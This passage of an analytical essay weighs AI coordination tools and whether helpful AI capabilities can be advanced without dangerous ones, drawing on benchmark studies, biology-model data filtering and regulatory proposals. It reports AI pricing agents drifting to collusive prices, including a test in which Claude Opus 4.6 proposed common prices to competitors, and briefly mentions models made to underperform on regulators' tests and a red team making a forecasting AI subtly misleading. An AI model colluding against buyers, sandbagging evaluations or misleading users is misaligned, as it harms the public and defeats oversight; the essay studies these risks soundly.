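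In Forethought's design, the arbitrator first checks its understanding of the contract with both sides. If a dispute arises, it collects records, interviews both sides, considers how the law applies and how each party would see the case, and explains its decision. Either side can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger fee for a human review. Forethought thinks current AI can do basic versions of most of these steps but can't yet handle conflicting evidence about events in the physical world. Courts would also have to recognise the decisions, unless the contract could enforce itself, for example by releasing money held in escrow.

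Another proposal would help the public check on institutions. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of innocent people because of faults in its Horizon software. Forethought argues that an AI with access to internal records could compare them with an institution's public claims and flag contradictions for a human to investigate. The simplest version would only speed up the work of inspectors who already have the right to see the records, which makes it one of the easier tools to introduce.

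### The same tool in the hands of a cartel

Now suppose that two sellers make the same product at a cost of 40 a unit, and competition keeps the price at 45. They hire the mediator that helped our buyer and seller, tell it their costs and sales in confidence, and ask it for a deal that both would like. It proposes that they both charge 60. Buyers lose 15 on every unit they still buy, and the sellers gain the same amount. The mediator does the same job as before, but this deal makes society poorer, because a buyer who would pay no more than 50 stops buying and the surplus of 10 from that sale is lost.

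An AI auditor that helps two governments trust an arms treaty could also help companies trust a price-fixing agreement. Cartels often break up because a member secretly offers discounts, and a confidential check of each seller's invoices would reveal the discounts.

Pricing software can raise prices even without a mediator. In a 2020 study, Emilio Calvano and his colleagues let simple learning algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate, but they ended up earning most of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the higher level. But the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior, which would hardly be practical for real companies.

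Language models need far less practice. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 soon settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes to the instructions, none of which mentioned collusion, greatly affected how high the prices went. In early 2026, the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business and told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model proposed common prices to its competitors.

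Simulated markets are simpler than real ones, so the evidence from German petrol stations is important. The economist Stephanie Assad and her colleagues studied these stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors, which suggests that the software weakened competition instead of just helping stations to run more efficiently.

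A shared intermediary is even closer to the mediator in the example. In 2024, the United States Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their properties and that the software used this data to help them avoid competing. RealPage denied wrongdoing. Whether or not the allegations are true, landlords had an ordinary commercial reason to use the service and could do so without thinking of themselves as part of a conspiracy.

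### Which coordination tools favour defence

Forethought recognises these dangers, and those it lists include AI companies colluding against the public, small groups plotting coups, and people becoming more selfish as automated deals replace social ties. It calls its proposals "defence-favoured" because it does not want to speed up every coordination tool. It expects the right ones to raise productivity, help countries avoid wars and help large groups resist exploitation by small ones. It also thinks some may be close to necessary for a safe transition to advanced AI, since competition will otherwise push developers to race.

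A coup shows why confidentiality matters. Suppose a general needs ten officers to join him, and each has a 10% chance of reporting him. The chance that none of them reports him is only 35%. If a confidential matching tool could identify sympathetic officers and reduce each one's chance of reporting him from 10% to 1%, the chance that the plot stays secret would rise to 90%.

For large groups, the main obstacle is usually communication. An AI facilitator that interviews every member would therefore help a million citizens far more than ten plotters, who can already talk to each other easily. As a rough rule, tools that save time, such as open facilitation, probably favour the public, while tools that keep secrets are more useful to conspirators. One exception is the treaty auditor, which keeps secrets but may be one of the most valuable tools of all.

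Tools for making binding commitments create risks of their own. In the territorial dispute, a war is worth 35 to each country. If one country hands its weapons to an automated system that will attack unless it gets 60, the other does better by accepting the remaining 40 than by fighting. Each country therefore has a reason to bind itself first. If both do so at the same time, their demands total 120 and war follows automatically. Forethought warned in 2025 of such a race to make credible threats. It also worried that humanity might lock in important choices before it is wise enough to make them well. An unbreakable treaty is excellent if its terms are right, but it also prevents anyone from correcting a mistake.

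Forethought says it is "not yet confident" which designs are best, and that it hasn't seen a convincing analysis from anyone else. It still favours early work because it thinks companies will build these tools anyway and may give less attention to the harm. That is a fair reason to work on the design of a tool that is coming soon, but a weaker reason to speed up a confidential tool that nobody else is building.

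Forethought expects businesses to pay for faster negotiation, arbitration and matchmaking. Treaty verification still has few customers, and confidential monitoring may need a lot of money up front. Forethought also expects diplomats to adopt coordination tools more slowly than companies do. A funder who wants to reduce catastrophic risk would therefore find neglected work in verification and diplomacy, where failure would also do the most damage.

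### Whether wide access would limit abuse

80,000 Hours accepts that better coordination could help someone seize power, and that the most powerful people will get the best tools by default. It proposes making the tools widely available and equipping important institutions with them, so that no single group gains a dangerous advantage. It also guesses that genuinely malicious people are uncommon.

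Wide access does help when the harm comes from an imbalance. If only the landlord has a skilled AI negotiator, the tenant will probably get a worse deal, and giving the tenant one too should correct much of that. Wide access could also help buyers resist the cartel. If the cartel costs 10,000 buyers 15 each, none of them would spend a day organising a response, but AI delegates might arrange a joint order from a new supplier for a few cents per buyer.

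Coordination tools help much less when the harm comes from the agreement itself. A cartel becomes stronger as more sellers join, so giving every seller the same confidential mediator would make the problem worse. Sellers don't have to be malicious to join, since wanting a higher price is enough.

Coordination tools may also favour some users even when everyone has equal access. Forethought notes that facilitation, arbitration and negotiation could need a lot of computing power, which would give wealthy users an advantage. A commenter on its article asks who would control the systems through which everyone makes agreements. A company that ran the mediator for a whole industry would know every firm's negotiating limits and could quietly favour one side.

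Access therefore needs to come with oversight. Competition authorities could require mediators that handle prices to keep records for inspection. That would deter cartels, but the same power could let a government spy on opposition groups that use a mediator to organise. Forethought sees this conflict between preventing collusion and preventing surveillance in its own matchmaking proposal, and doesn't claim to know how to resolve it. Inspectors could be allowed to examine price discussions between competing sellers but not political discussions between citizens, though the law would have to define the difference and an independent body would have to enforce it.

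## Whether helpful capabilities can be advanced without dangerous ones

An AI mediator that can find a fair price for a buyer and a seller can also find a profitable price for a cartel. Developers face a similar problem earlier, when they build the model that the tool runs on. If every model that is better at forecasting is also better at designing weapons, nobody can advance forecasting without also advancing weapons design.

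All three positions depend on capabilities being separable to some degree. People who prioritize risk-reducing tools hope to have them before the dangers arrive, and people who prioritize direct benefits hope for cures that don't come with new weapons. A tool that serves both goals is much less attractive if building it helps attackers just as much. If all capabilities advanced together, the only choice left would be how fast AI as a whole should advance.

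### Why test scores move together

The main evidence that helpful and dangerous capabilities are hard to separate is that AI models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 between two tests in the same field, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between tests in different fields. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as a second coding test would.

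In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether this pattern extends to tests of safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including school mathematics and medical questions, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. They calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that spreads the models as far apart as possible. They called each model's value on this component its "capabilities score".

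This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. Among 27 base models, which had not received the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, it accounted for 78.3%.

Such shares are less surprising than they look. If b tests all have the same correlation r with each other, the first component captures

(1 + (b − 1) × r) ÷ b

of the variation. The average correlation between the chat models' benchmarks was 0.675, and 12 tests with that correlation give 70%. So the 70.8% is mostly another way of stating the average correlation. Twelve unrelated tests would give 8%, and a correlation of only 0.5 would already give 54%.

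Ren and his co-authors next compared the capabilities score with models' results on safety benchmarks. They arranged every safety score so that higher means safer.

| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with the capabilities score |
|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when choosing between people | 0.33 |
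| Resisting human-written attempts to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Lacking hazardous knowledge of computer security | −0.86 |
| Lacking hazardous knowledge of biology | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly measured general capability, so a company could train a larger model and present the higher scores as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". The last two rows matter more for separability, because they show that models with more general capability also knew more that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer.

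The choice of metric can also hide progress on safety. Across models, accuracy on a general knowledge test had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score but only 0.20 with a separate measure of calibration. Suppose one model assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, while another assigns 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. A funder who wants models whose confidence matches their accuracy should measure calibration directly, because a better Brier score may only reflect a larger model.

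The 2024 study compared models ranging from well under a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) to more than a hundred billion, and almost any two abilities will seem linked across such a wide range of sizes. But the pattern also appears among recent models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a leaderboard from July 2026 and found 96 model configurations (each one model at one setting for how long it reasons) with scores on all 12 benchmarks studied. The first component captured 79.4% of the variation in scores. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require using tools, and by a rule Zhu set in advance, they did not count as measuring a separate ability.

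### One ability, or many that developers improve together

A correlation between two abilities across models doesn't show that a developer who deliberately improves one will also improve the other. Similarly, hospitals that are good at heart surgery may also be good at treating cancer, but that could be because rich hospitals can pay for both. In that case, training better heart surgeons wouldn't improve cancer treatment.

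Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves every capability. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Differential AI development is close to impossible in the deep world, at least for general-purpose models. In the contingent world, a developer can leave out a dangerous ability by not paying to improve it.

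Newer models are better at nearly everything, partly because their developers had more time to work on everything. To account for this, Zhu removed the trend over time from each benchmark. The main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common then fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5 to 33 percentage points, and the main factor remained dominant. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) adjusted for size in an older group of models, which, according to Zhu, lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Time and size probably explain some of the pattern but not most of it.

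After accounting for general capability, Epoch AI found a smaller second pattern in its data, which it nicknamed "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models were unusually good at carrying out tasks on a computer and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The pattern was of borderline statistical significance, but it fits what Anthropic was trying to build, and the extra work on computer tasks apparently didn't make Claude exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as a little evidence for the contingent world.

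General-purpose AI models differ only slightly in which kinds of question they are unusually good at. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) studies software that picks which AI model should answer each question. One statistical model gave every AI a single ability score and every question a difficulty. Adding eight traits, so that an AI could be unusually good at particular kinds of question, raised the typical probability assigned to the correct prediction only from about 76% to 79%. The AIs tested included cheap ones that were worse at almost everything, so specialisation may matter more among the very best models.

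Small differences between test scores can still help with prediction. When Zhu hid the results of each work-related benchmark in turn, a model's average score on the remaining tests explained 77% of the variation in the hidden results, while three separate factors explained 81%. That advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, so it is weak evidence that developers could advance some abilities much further than others.

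### Uneven abilities and specialised systems

Larger gaps appear when tests move away from text. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor across 156 models. They then gave ten models adapted versions of psychological tests. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to reopen boxes that must be empty. On one version of this test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from images alone and 0.99 with a text description added. People did about equally well either way. The tested models are now fairly old, and newer ones may have closed some of the gap.

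AI is further behind in physical work. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Stanford's latest AI Index reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, while scores for AI agents that write software have risen sharply. Progress in one field evidently doesn't carry over immediately to every other field.

The best evidence that helpful capabilities can be separated from dangerous ones comes from narrow systems, which benchmark studies leave out. AlphaGo played Go better than any human, GraphCast forecasts the weather, and the program in the Swedish screening trial scores mammograms, but none of them can write a computer program or explain how a virus spreads. Without such systems, the correlations in benchmark studies describe only models whose developers wanted them to be good at everything. Benchmarks may also understate the abilities of partly specialised models.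 *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes a warning from Epoch AI that specialised models can score low on Epoch's index despite being very capable in their own field.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a specialised system will usually beat a general one at its own task because it can devote all its capacity to that task. That seems right for tasks with plenty of data and a clear measure of success, such as weather forecasting. It is less convincing for language tasks, where general models overtook many specialised ones.

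People who want to build risk-reducing tools first face a problem, because tools meant to help with dangerous AI may be harder to separate from it than tools with direct benefits. Many tools with direct benefits, such as cancer screening, can run on specialised systems that add very little to dangerous capabilities. But geopolitical forecasting, policy advice and negotiation need broad knowledge and language, so developers usually build tools for them on general-purpose models.

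### Understanding the world and building technology

In a 2024 Forethought article, Finnveden distinguishes two parts of general intelligence: understanding and predicting the world, and building new technology. The first includes forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, and the second includes coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. He suspects, but is not confident, that more progress on understanding relative to building would make the world safer, because new technology can cause accidents or reach the wrong people.

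He gives four reasons why the two might need different methods:

- Builders usually get better feedback. A programmer can run the code at once, but a government may never learn whether its strategy prevented a war.
- Precise mathematical models are easier to make and more useful for technology. An engineer can calculate the load on a bridge much more reliably than a diplomat can calculate how a rival will react.
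- Technical problems split more easily into separate parts, while understanding a political crisis means combining messy evidence from history, economics and psychology.
- Political bias does more damage to judgements about policy than to judgements about circuits, so correcting for it is a larger part of the work.

Finnveden accepts that all four have exceptions. For example, feedback is slow in drug trials and fairly good for short-term election forecasts. His claim requires only that the groups differ enough on average for some research to help one more than the other.

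Forecasting is one example of what such research could be. He imagines AI systems writing, answering and settling so many questions about tomorrow's news that a model could learn directly from the results. Forecasts of 1 to 12 months would provide too little data for that, so researchers would compare kinds of reasoning and teach models the ones that worked. Beyond a year, they would have to rely on human feedback and lessons from the shorter forecasts. He would also like a capable model that has seen nothing from the last 3 or even 30 years, so that researchers could test long-range methods on events that have already happened.

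Finnveden tries to separate helpful capabilities from dangerous ones when choosing which research to recommend. For example, a model ignorant of the past hundred years would need a lot of artificial training text, because too little real text survives from before then. But he doesn't recommend research on how to train models on artificial text, since it would strengthen AI in general and companies will probably do it anyway.

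Finnveden's support for "scalable oversight" is more controversial. This is research into how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check, for example by breaking an argument into steps and checking a few of them. He expects it to help most where feedback is poor, and so to advance understanding more than building. Ren and colleagues found that scores on two sets of questions used in this research correlated with general capability at 0.78 and 0.89, and they regard much of the field as ordinary capabilities work under another name.

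The disagreement is partly about what those tests measure. A model scores well on them by answering hard questions correctly, whereas oversight succeeds if a person can tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one. Researchers could test an oversight method by keeping the model the same and comparing how often people reach the truth with and without the method. Ren and his co-authors warn that other fields have drifted away from such controlled tests because using a better model is an easier way to improve a score. Their result is a good reason to distrust the usual tests, but it doesn't show that the methods can't be separated from general capabilities.

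Finnveden also wants AI to be better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones. A developer who trains a model only to change minds makes it better at both. Rewarding the model for leaving people with more accurate beliefs might improve only its ability to persuade them of true claims, but the developer would need questions with known answers, which are much easier to find in geography than in foreign policy.

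### The effect on the pace of AI

Developing a helpful tool can do harm even if the tool has no dangerous use, because the work may bring forward more powerful AI and leave less time to prepare. In its appendices, Forethought treats this as a downside to weigh, and for some tools the downside is tiny.

Automated negotiation is one of its examples. A better negotiation tool does little to improve the underlying models, so it could affect the pace of AI progress in only two ways. Excitement about the tool might speed progress up by attracting investment to AI, or the project might slow it down by drawing talented people away from more central work. If 50 of 50,000 people working to advance AI spent two years on negotiation tools instead, progress would slow by about 0.1%, which is less than a day over the two years.

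Other tools have larger spillovers. Software that automates research in one field may help to automate it in others, including AI itself. For these tools, Forethought compares the benefit of having the tool earlier with the better preparation that slower AI progress would have allowed. The comparison can be written as a simple rule. If having the tool earlier cuts the risk of catastrophe by b, the work brings advanced AI forward by d months, and each lost month of preparation adds w to the risk, the tool is worth building when

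b > w × d.

The next table uses invented numbers and assumes that each lost month adds 0.2 percentage points.

| Project | Cut in risk from having the tool earlier | Advanced AI arrives sooner by | Risk added by lost preparation | Overall effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation tool | 0.1 points | No change | 0 | Falls by 0.1 |
| Forecasting service that uses an existing model | 0.1 points | 3 days | 0.02 points | Falls by 0.08 |
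| New general model trained to predict the results of actions | 0.2 points | 1 month | 0.2 points | No change |
| Automated AI researcher, intended for safety work | 0.5 points | 6 months | 1.2 points | Rises by 0.7 |

If a month of preparation is worth only 0.05 points, all four projects reduce the risk. A month is worth little if governments and companies would waste it, but a lot if safety researchers are close to a solution. People estimate this value differently, which is largely why those who agree about a tool's benefits can still disagree about building it.

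The second and third rows show two different ways of improving forecasts. Better scaffolding, questions and interfaces add little to what the underlying model can do on other tasks. But training a general model on millions of forecasting questions might also make it a better planner, because an agent that plans has to predict what each possible action will lead to before it chooses one.

Suppose an agent must take 20 steps to finish a job, and a single bad choice ruins the job. If its predictions about which action will work are right 90% of the time, it finishes 12% of such jobs. At 95%, it finishes 36%. A small gain in prediction could therefore make an agent much more capable, whether its job is organising a vaccination campaign or breaking into a bank.

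It isn't clear how much forecasting skill would transfer to agents. Learning to predict elections, for example, may not help an agent predict what a line of code will do. The transfer should be stronger for the conditional forecasts that officials want, because an agent choosing between actions makes the same kind of prediction. Tests on rare events and work with officials help people more than agents, so funders who worry about the pace of AI have another reason to pay for them.

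If companies would soon train the same model anyway, a funder makes both the tool and advanced AI arrive only slightly earlier. Forethought adds that the balance may shift over time, because giving up useful applications means losing more as AI takes over more of the important work.

Another option, which Forethought calls "differential paradigm development", is to change how developers build AI instead of which tools they build. For example, an agent made of language models that pass written messages to each other may be easier to inspect than one trained from start to finish to get results, because people can read the messages. A safer design could carry over into every later application. However, promoting such a design may speed up AI in general more than any single tool would, and the largest companies may ignore it if another design works better.

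### Leaving data out of a biology model

Evo 2, a model of DNA, is a test case for separating helpful uses from dangerous ones. It learned by predicting the next letter in DNA sequences, using about 9 trillion letters from all the main branches of life. It can predict how a genetic change is likely to affect an organism, which could help researchers find mutations that cause disease. The same kind of skill, applied to viruses that infect people, could help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon.

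Its developers dealt with this by excluding data on viruses that can infect human cells, and the model became worse at predictions about human viruses, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes the exclusion as covering viruses of eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. So the model probably also became less useful to researchers who study diseases of crops or livestock.

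Data filtering made a model that anyone can download less helpful with the most dangerous part of biology, while leaving it useful in the rest. This is better evidence that capabilities can be separated than any correlation between benchmarks, because someone deliberately removed one ability and the reported losses were mostly where intended. But the filtering also removed help that vaccine researchers would have wanted, because although it can separate human viruses from human genes, it can't separate good uses of knowledge about a virus from bad ones.

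The exclusion is also not permanent, because people who download the model can train it further on their own data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* tested how far later training could restore what filtering had removed from a smaller version of Evo 2, and concluded that filtering isn't enough protection by itself. Filtering probably raises the skill and effort that misuse requires, which may stop some people but not a well-equipped group. *The time window before biological AI spreads* recommends that evaluators consider, before a model's release, what it might do with additional data as well as what it can already do.

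Other developers have set similar limits. *Protein Set Transformer* reports that the first Evo model and the open version of ESM3, a protein model, were also trained without viral data. The public website for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, blocks certain viral proteins. A company that runs its model on a website can later expand or withdraw approved laboratories' access, which it can't do once it has published the model.

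Virologists still want models that work well on viruses, and some are building them. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* introduces one, LucaVirus, and notes that technical and biosafety problems had held back the use of Evo-type models in virology. The developers of Protein Set Transformer also trained on viruses. They checked the risk first and judged it low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in their training data infect humans. If each team judges the risk for itself, the most permissive team largely determines what becomes available.

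### Giving defenders access first

Filtering is even less suitable for computer security, because defenders and attackers need nearly the same skill. A program that finds a flaw in a hospital's software is useful to both an engineer trying to fix it and a criminal trying to exploit it. AI companies have therefore tried to separate these uses by deciding who gets the capability first.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work instead of releasing it to the public. The organisations included large technology and security companies and groups that maintain widely used software. OpenAI restricted some of a model's capabilities rather than the whole model. Its September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a release that began with a limited set of organisations and then expanded to paying customers. According to Axios's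 *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the public version refuses advanced requests about computer security, and only a small group of testers gets the full capability.

A head start can help defenders a lot. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and the engineers who maintain that software can fix 10 a day. If they get the model 60 days before attackers have anything similar, they can fix 600 of the flaws before attackers start. If everyone gets it on the same day, all 1,000 flaws are still there when attackers start.

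People without access still benefit from some of this work. A small hospital can install a repaired operating system without having the model itself. But nobody with access is likely to check the hospital's custom booking system, and its own staff can't use the strongest tool to check it. Independent researchers who find flaws in neglected software also have to wait for access, as do many organisations in poorer countries unless a company chooses them as partners. Each published repair can also show attackers where a flaw was, which puts anyone who is slow to install it at greater risk.

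How long the advantage lasts depends on other developers. If a rival releases an equally capable model without restrictions after 20 days, the engineers in the example will have fixed only 200 flaws. Restricting access also lets a private company decide who counts as a defender. It could favour its own customers, or refuse access to a competitor that protects millions of people. An independent body could instead choose the first users based on how many people depend on their software, but it would have to decide quickly, because any delay would shorten the head start.

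### Restrict, permit, encourage

MacAskill would have an international project restrict some AI capabilities, permit others and encourage the most helpful ones. In his Forethought note, he describes the ability to do AI research, including chip design, as the most worrying.

His reason is that fully automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Society might then move quickly from systems that are easy to control to ones that are not. A developer with a small lead could also turn it into a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thinks people would have much more time to deal with other dangers without that acceleration.

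The restriction would apply only to training runs that exceed a set amount of computing power and aim to build an AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or produce another potentially catastrophic technology, such as engineered pathogens. Only the international project could carry out such a run. A company could train an equally large model for medicine or forecasting.

MacAskill describes two ways to enforce this. Companies could need permission for every training run above the limit, which they would get if they were trustworthy, accepted oversight and agreed not to work on automating AI research. Alternatively, companies could train without permission, but producing a model with the forbidden ability would be illegal. He considers the first more restrictive and the second riskier. Only a handful of companies could afford training runs of this size, so inspectors could work inside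 each one and test models during training. Staff could report violations, and penalties could include prison.

He expects this to meet less resistance than a ban on all advanced AI development outside the project. Companies could keep making money, which should weaken their opposition. Countries outside the project would get many of AI's benefits and so have less reason to start a rival effort.

The hardest part is deciding which models can "meaningfully" automate AI research, as a reader pointed out under the note. Suppose programming, a large part of that research, takes up 40% of a researcher's time, and an AI assistant makes it five times as fast. Work that took 100 hours then takes 68, so the researcher gets about 47% more done, or less if waiting for chips is the main delay. That assistant might be an ordinary product for software companies. Amodei says AI has already begun to speed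 up AI research considerably, so a broad definition could cover models that people use every day.

Correlations between benchmarks make it harder to forbid some skills while permitting others. Suppose permitted and forbidden skills have a correlation of 0.68, the median Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different fields, and the scores follow bell curves. If the law forbids models more than one standard deviation above average at AI research, it would forbid about 69% of models that are two standard deviations above average at permitted work. A rule meant to be narrow would then block most of the best general-purpose models. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because developers now have no reason to hold back a model's research skills, but under this law they would. In Epoch AI's "contingent" world, they could do so fairly easily.

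MacAskill answers that a law can work without a precise boundary. Fraud is illegal even though no statute lists every way to commit it. The comparison is reasonable for a company that deliberately builds an automated AI researcher and hides it, but less helpful for one that trains a very good programming model and discovers afterwards that it can also design experiments. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by setting a numerical limit, such as forbidding any model that lets a team finish a standard set of AI research projects more than twice as fast. They would still have to guard against companies that make a model perform badly on the test.

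He also names two problems that might prove too difficult to solve. The list of forbidden capabilities could omit a dangerous one, and outsiders could add a forbidden capability to a permitted model by training it further, as can happen with Evo 2. He would still accept a slightly higher risk from dangerous capabilities in exchange for the helpful ones. That trade is easier to justify for specialised systems such as GraphCast, which are a long way from being able to do AI research, than for the general-purpose models that would provide most of the forecasting and policy advice he wants to encourage.

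## How priorities are set

A government could use MacAskill's three groups to decide which capabilities to restrict, but it would still have to choose which helpful tool to fund first. 80,000 Hours favours projects that companies have little commercial reason to pursue, that are unlikely to advance dangerous capabilities, and that do more for helpful users than for harmful ones. It admits that choosing projects this way is "much easier said than done". In his 2024 article for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden also asks whether the work will still matter a few years later.

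A tool could pass all four tests and still do little good, because it is too weak, arrives too late or finds no users. A fuller list, which also draws on the arguments about timing and adoption, has eight criteria:

- Effect on catastrophic risk: how much less likely or less severe would a catastrophe be if the right people used the tool in time?
- Benefit to general welfare: how much would the tool improve health, education or income even if no catastrophe threatened?
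- Counterfactual speed-up: how much earlier would the tool arrive because of the funder's money? The market test from 80,000 Hours is a shortcut to the answer.
- Durability: how much of that head start would survive the next few generations of AI models?
- Arrival before the danger: how likely is the tool to be ready in time?
- Balance of helpful and harmful use: would the tool do more for defenders and the public than for attackers and conspirators?
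- Spillover to dangerous capabilities: would the work make other, riskier systems arrive sooner? 80,000 Hours thinks fact-checkers are much safer to build than tools that rely on strategic planning or persuasion.
- Adoption: would the people whose decisions matter use the tool?

### Work that lasts

Finnveden sees two main ways for a project to become irrelevant. One is the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods which exploit more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human knowledge. For example, a developer might spend a year writing fixed steps for a forecasting bot to look up past rates. Finnveden expects future systems to move flexibly between kinds of evidence without such steps, so most of that work would be wasted. Software that writes and settles forecasting questions automatically should stay useful longer, because more computing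 power lets it produce more training data.

The other way is for a large company to do the same work with more money. AI companies already want agents that can work for longer and use ordinary software, so Finnveden would leave that work to them, even though it would also improve forecasting tools.

Some durable projects have to start early. Finnveden wants to test long-range forecasts with models that contain no information about recent years. One way to get them is to train a single model on documents in date order and save copies along the way. A company has to choose the order before training begins, and it won't risk an expensive run on this method until smaller trials show that it doesn't damage the model. Money for those trials is useful now but might be useless a year after the company has trained its model.

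The more durable project may not be ready before the danger arrives. Suppose a dangerous capability is 12 months away. A funder can pay for scaffolding that will be ready in 6 months and obsolete in 18, or for a dataset that will take two years to collect but stay useful for ten. The scaffolding is the better choice for that danger, although it fails the durability test. Finnveden accepts that even short-lived tools have some value, because the people who build them learn skills and a good demonstration may persuade others to invest.

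### Tools that people use

Finnveden most wants good advice to reach AI companies and governments, because they will make the most important decisions about advanced AI. He would start some projects inside AI companies, where developers can work closely with users and would have access to the best models. He tentatively thinks it is better to improve the tools elsewhere before offering them to governments, which are harder to work with. If the tools became powerful enough, he would want companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so each could check the others.

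Methods for improving human forecasting have existed for years, but few institutions have adopted them, which is a discouraging precedent for AI forecasting. Finnveden guesses that good forecasting habits help, but not enough for an outsider who has them to beat an experienced professional who doesn't, and that professions change their habits slowly. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, because AI developers already score their systems numerically and the advantage over human experts should eventually become too large to ignore. That may be true of banks, which lose money if their forecasts are worse than a rival's, but foreign ministries don't face that pressure.

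Which users matter depends on the funder's goal. Finnveden's example of a tool that is too narrow is software that finds and combines randomised trials of medical treatments. The software might work perfectly and still hardly improve anyone's strategy for dealing with advanced AI. A health ministry, however, could reasonably give it high priority.

### Measurement and judgement

Trials like the ones in Sweden and Nigeria can measure a tool's benefit to general welfare. Funders can also count users after a launch, but by then they have spent the money. Developers can check durability by testing whether the same scaffolding still helps a newer model. They can look for spillovers by testing a model's coding, planning and biology skills before and after training it for a particular tool.

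Researchers can also partly measure the potential for harm. Forethought describes an experiment in which a "red team", a group playing the attacker, makes a forecasting AI as subtly misleading as possible. Other people then use its advice to forecast events over the next year. If they make terrible forecasts and don't notice, officials shouldn't rely on similar systems for questions about the distant future, where nobody can check the answers in time.

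Counterfactual speed-up is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe when a tool would have arrived without the funder, though evaluators can ask whether other groups had started similar projects. Estimates of a tool's effect on catastrophic risk, and of its chance of arriving before the danger, depend almost entirely on judgement. So the more a funder cares about catastrophe, the more its ranking depends on the criteria with the weakest evidence. Funders therefore have good reason to publish the guesses behind their rankings, so that outsiders can correct them.

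### Scoring four tools

The next table shows scores for the four example tools. The numbers are illustrative, and someone who knew more about any of these tools might choose very different ones. The speed-up row combines counterfactual speed-up with durability by counting only the months of speed-up that last.

| Criterion | Cancer screening | Public forecasting | Treaty verification | Protein design |
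|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on catastrophic risk, out of 10 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Benefit to general welfare, out of 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Lasting speed-up | 1 month | 5 months | 12 months | 1 month |
| Chance of arriving before the danger | Not relevant | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of adoption | 75% | 50% | 15% | 80% |
| Points lost to harmful use | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Points lost to spillover | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
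| Risk score | 0 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Welfare score | 6 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

The risk score is the product of the effect on risk, the speed-up, the chance of arriving in time and the chance of adoption, minus the points lost. The forecasting system's risk score is therefore (4 × 5 × 0.8 × 0.5) − 2 = 6. The welfare score is the product of the benefit to welfare, the speed-up and the chance of adoption.

Multiplying the scores for each criterion matters because a tool that nobody adopts does no good. If a funder added them instead, the treaty tool could earn a high total for its large effect and long speed-up even with no chance of adoption.

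The order depends on how much weight the funder gives to the risk score. The rest of the weight goes to welfare.

| Tool | 20% weight on risk | 50% weight on risk | 80% weight on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Public forecasting | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Treaty verification | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Protein design | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The forecasting system ranks first or second in every column. It ranks first when the weight on risk is between about 27% and 71%. Protein design ranks above it at lower weights, and treaty verification ranks above it at higher weights. It falls to third only when the weight on risk is below about 14%, where cancer screening also ranks above it.

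This result is sensitive to the adoption estimates. If the chance that officials adopt the forecasting system is 25% instead of 50%, its risk score falls to 2 and its welfare score to 2.5, which moves it from first place to last at equal weights. Whether anyone will act on the forecasts is the most uncertain thing about forecasting tools, so a funder should investigate that before paying for more accuracy. The treaty tool's rank is just as sensitive. Doubling its chance of adoption to 30% would put it first at equal weights, with a score of 8.5.

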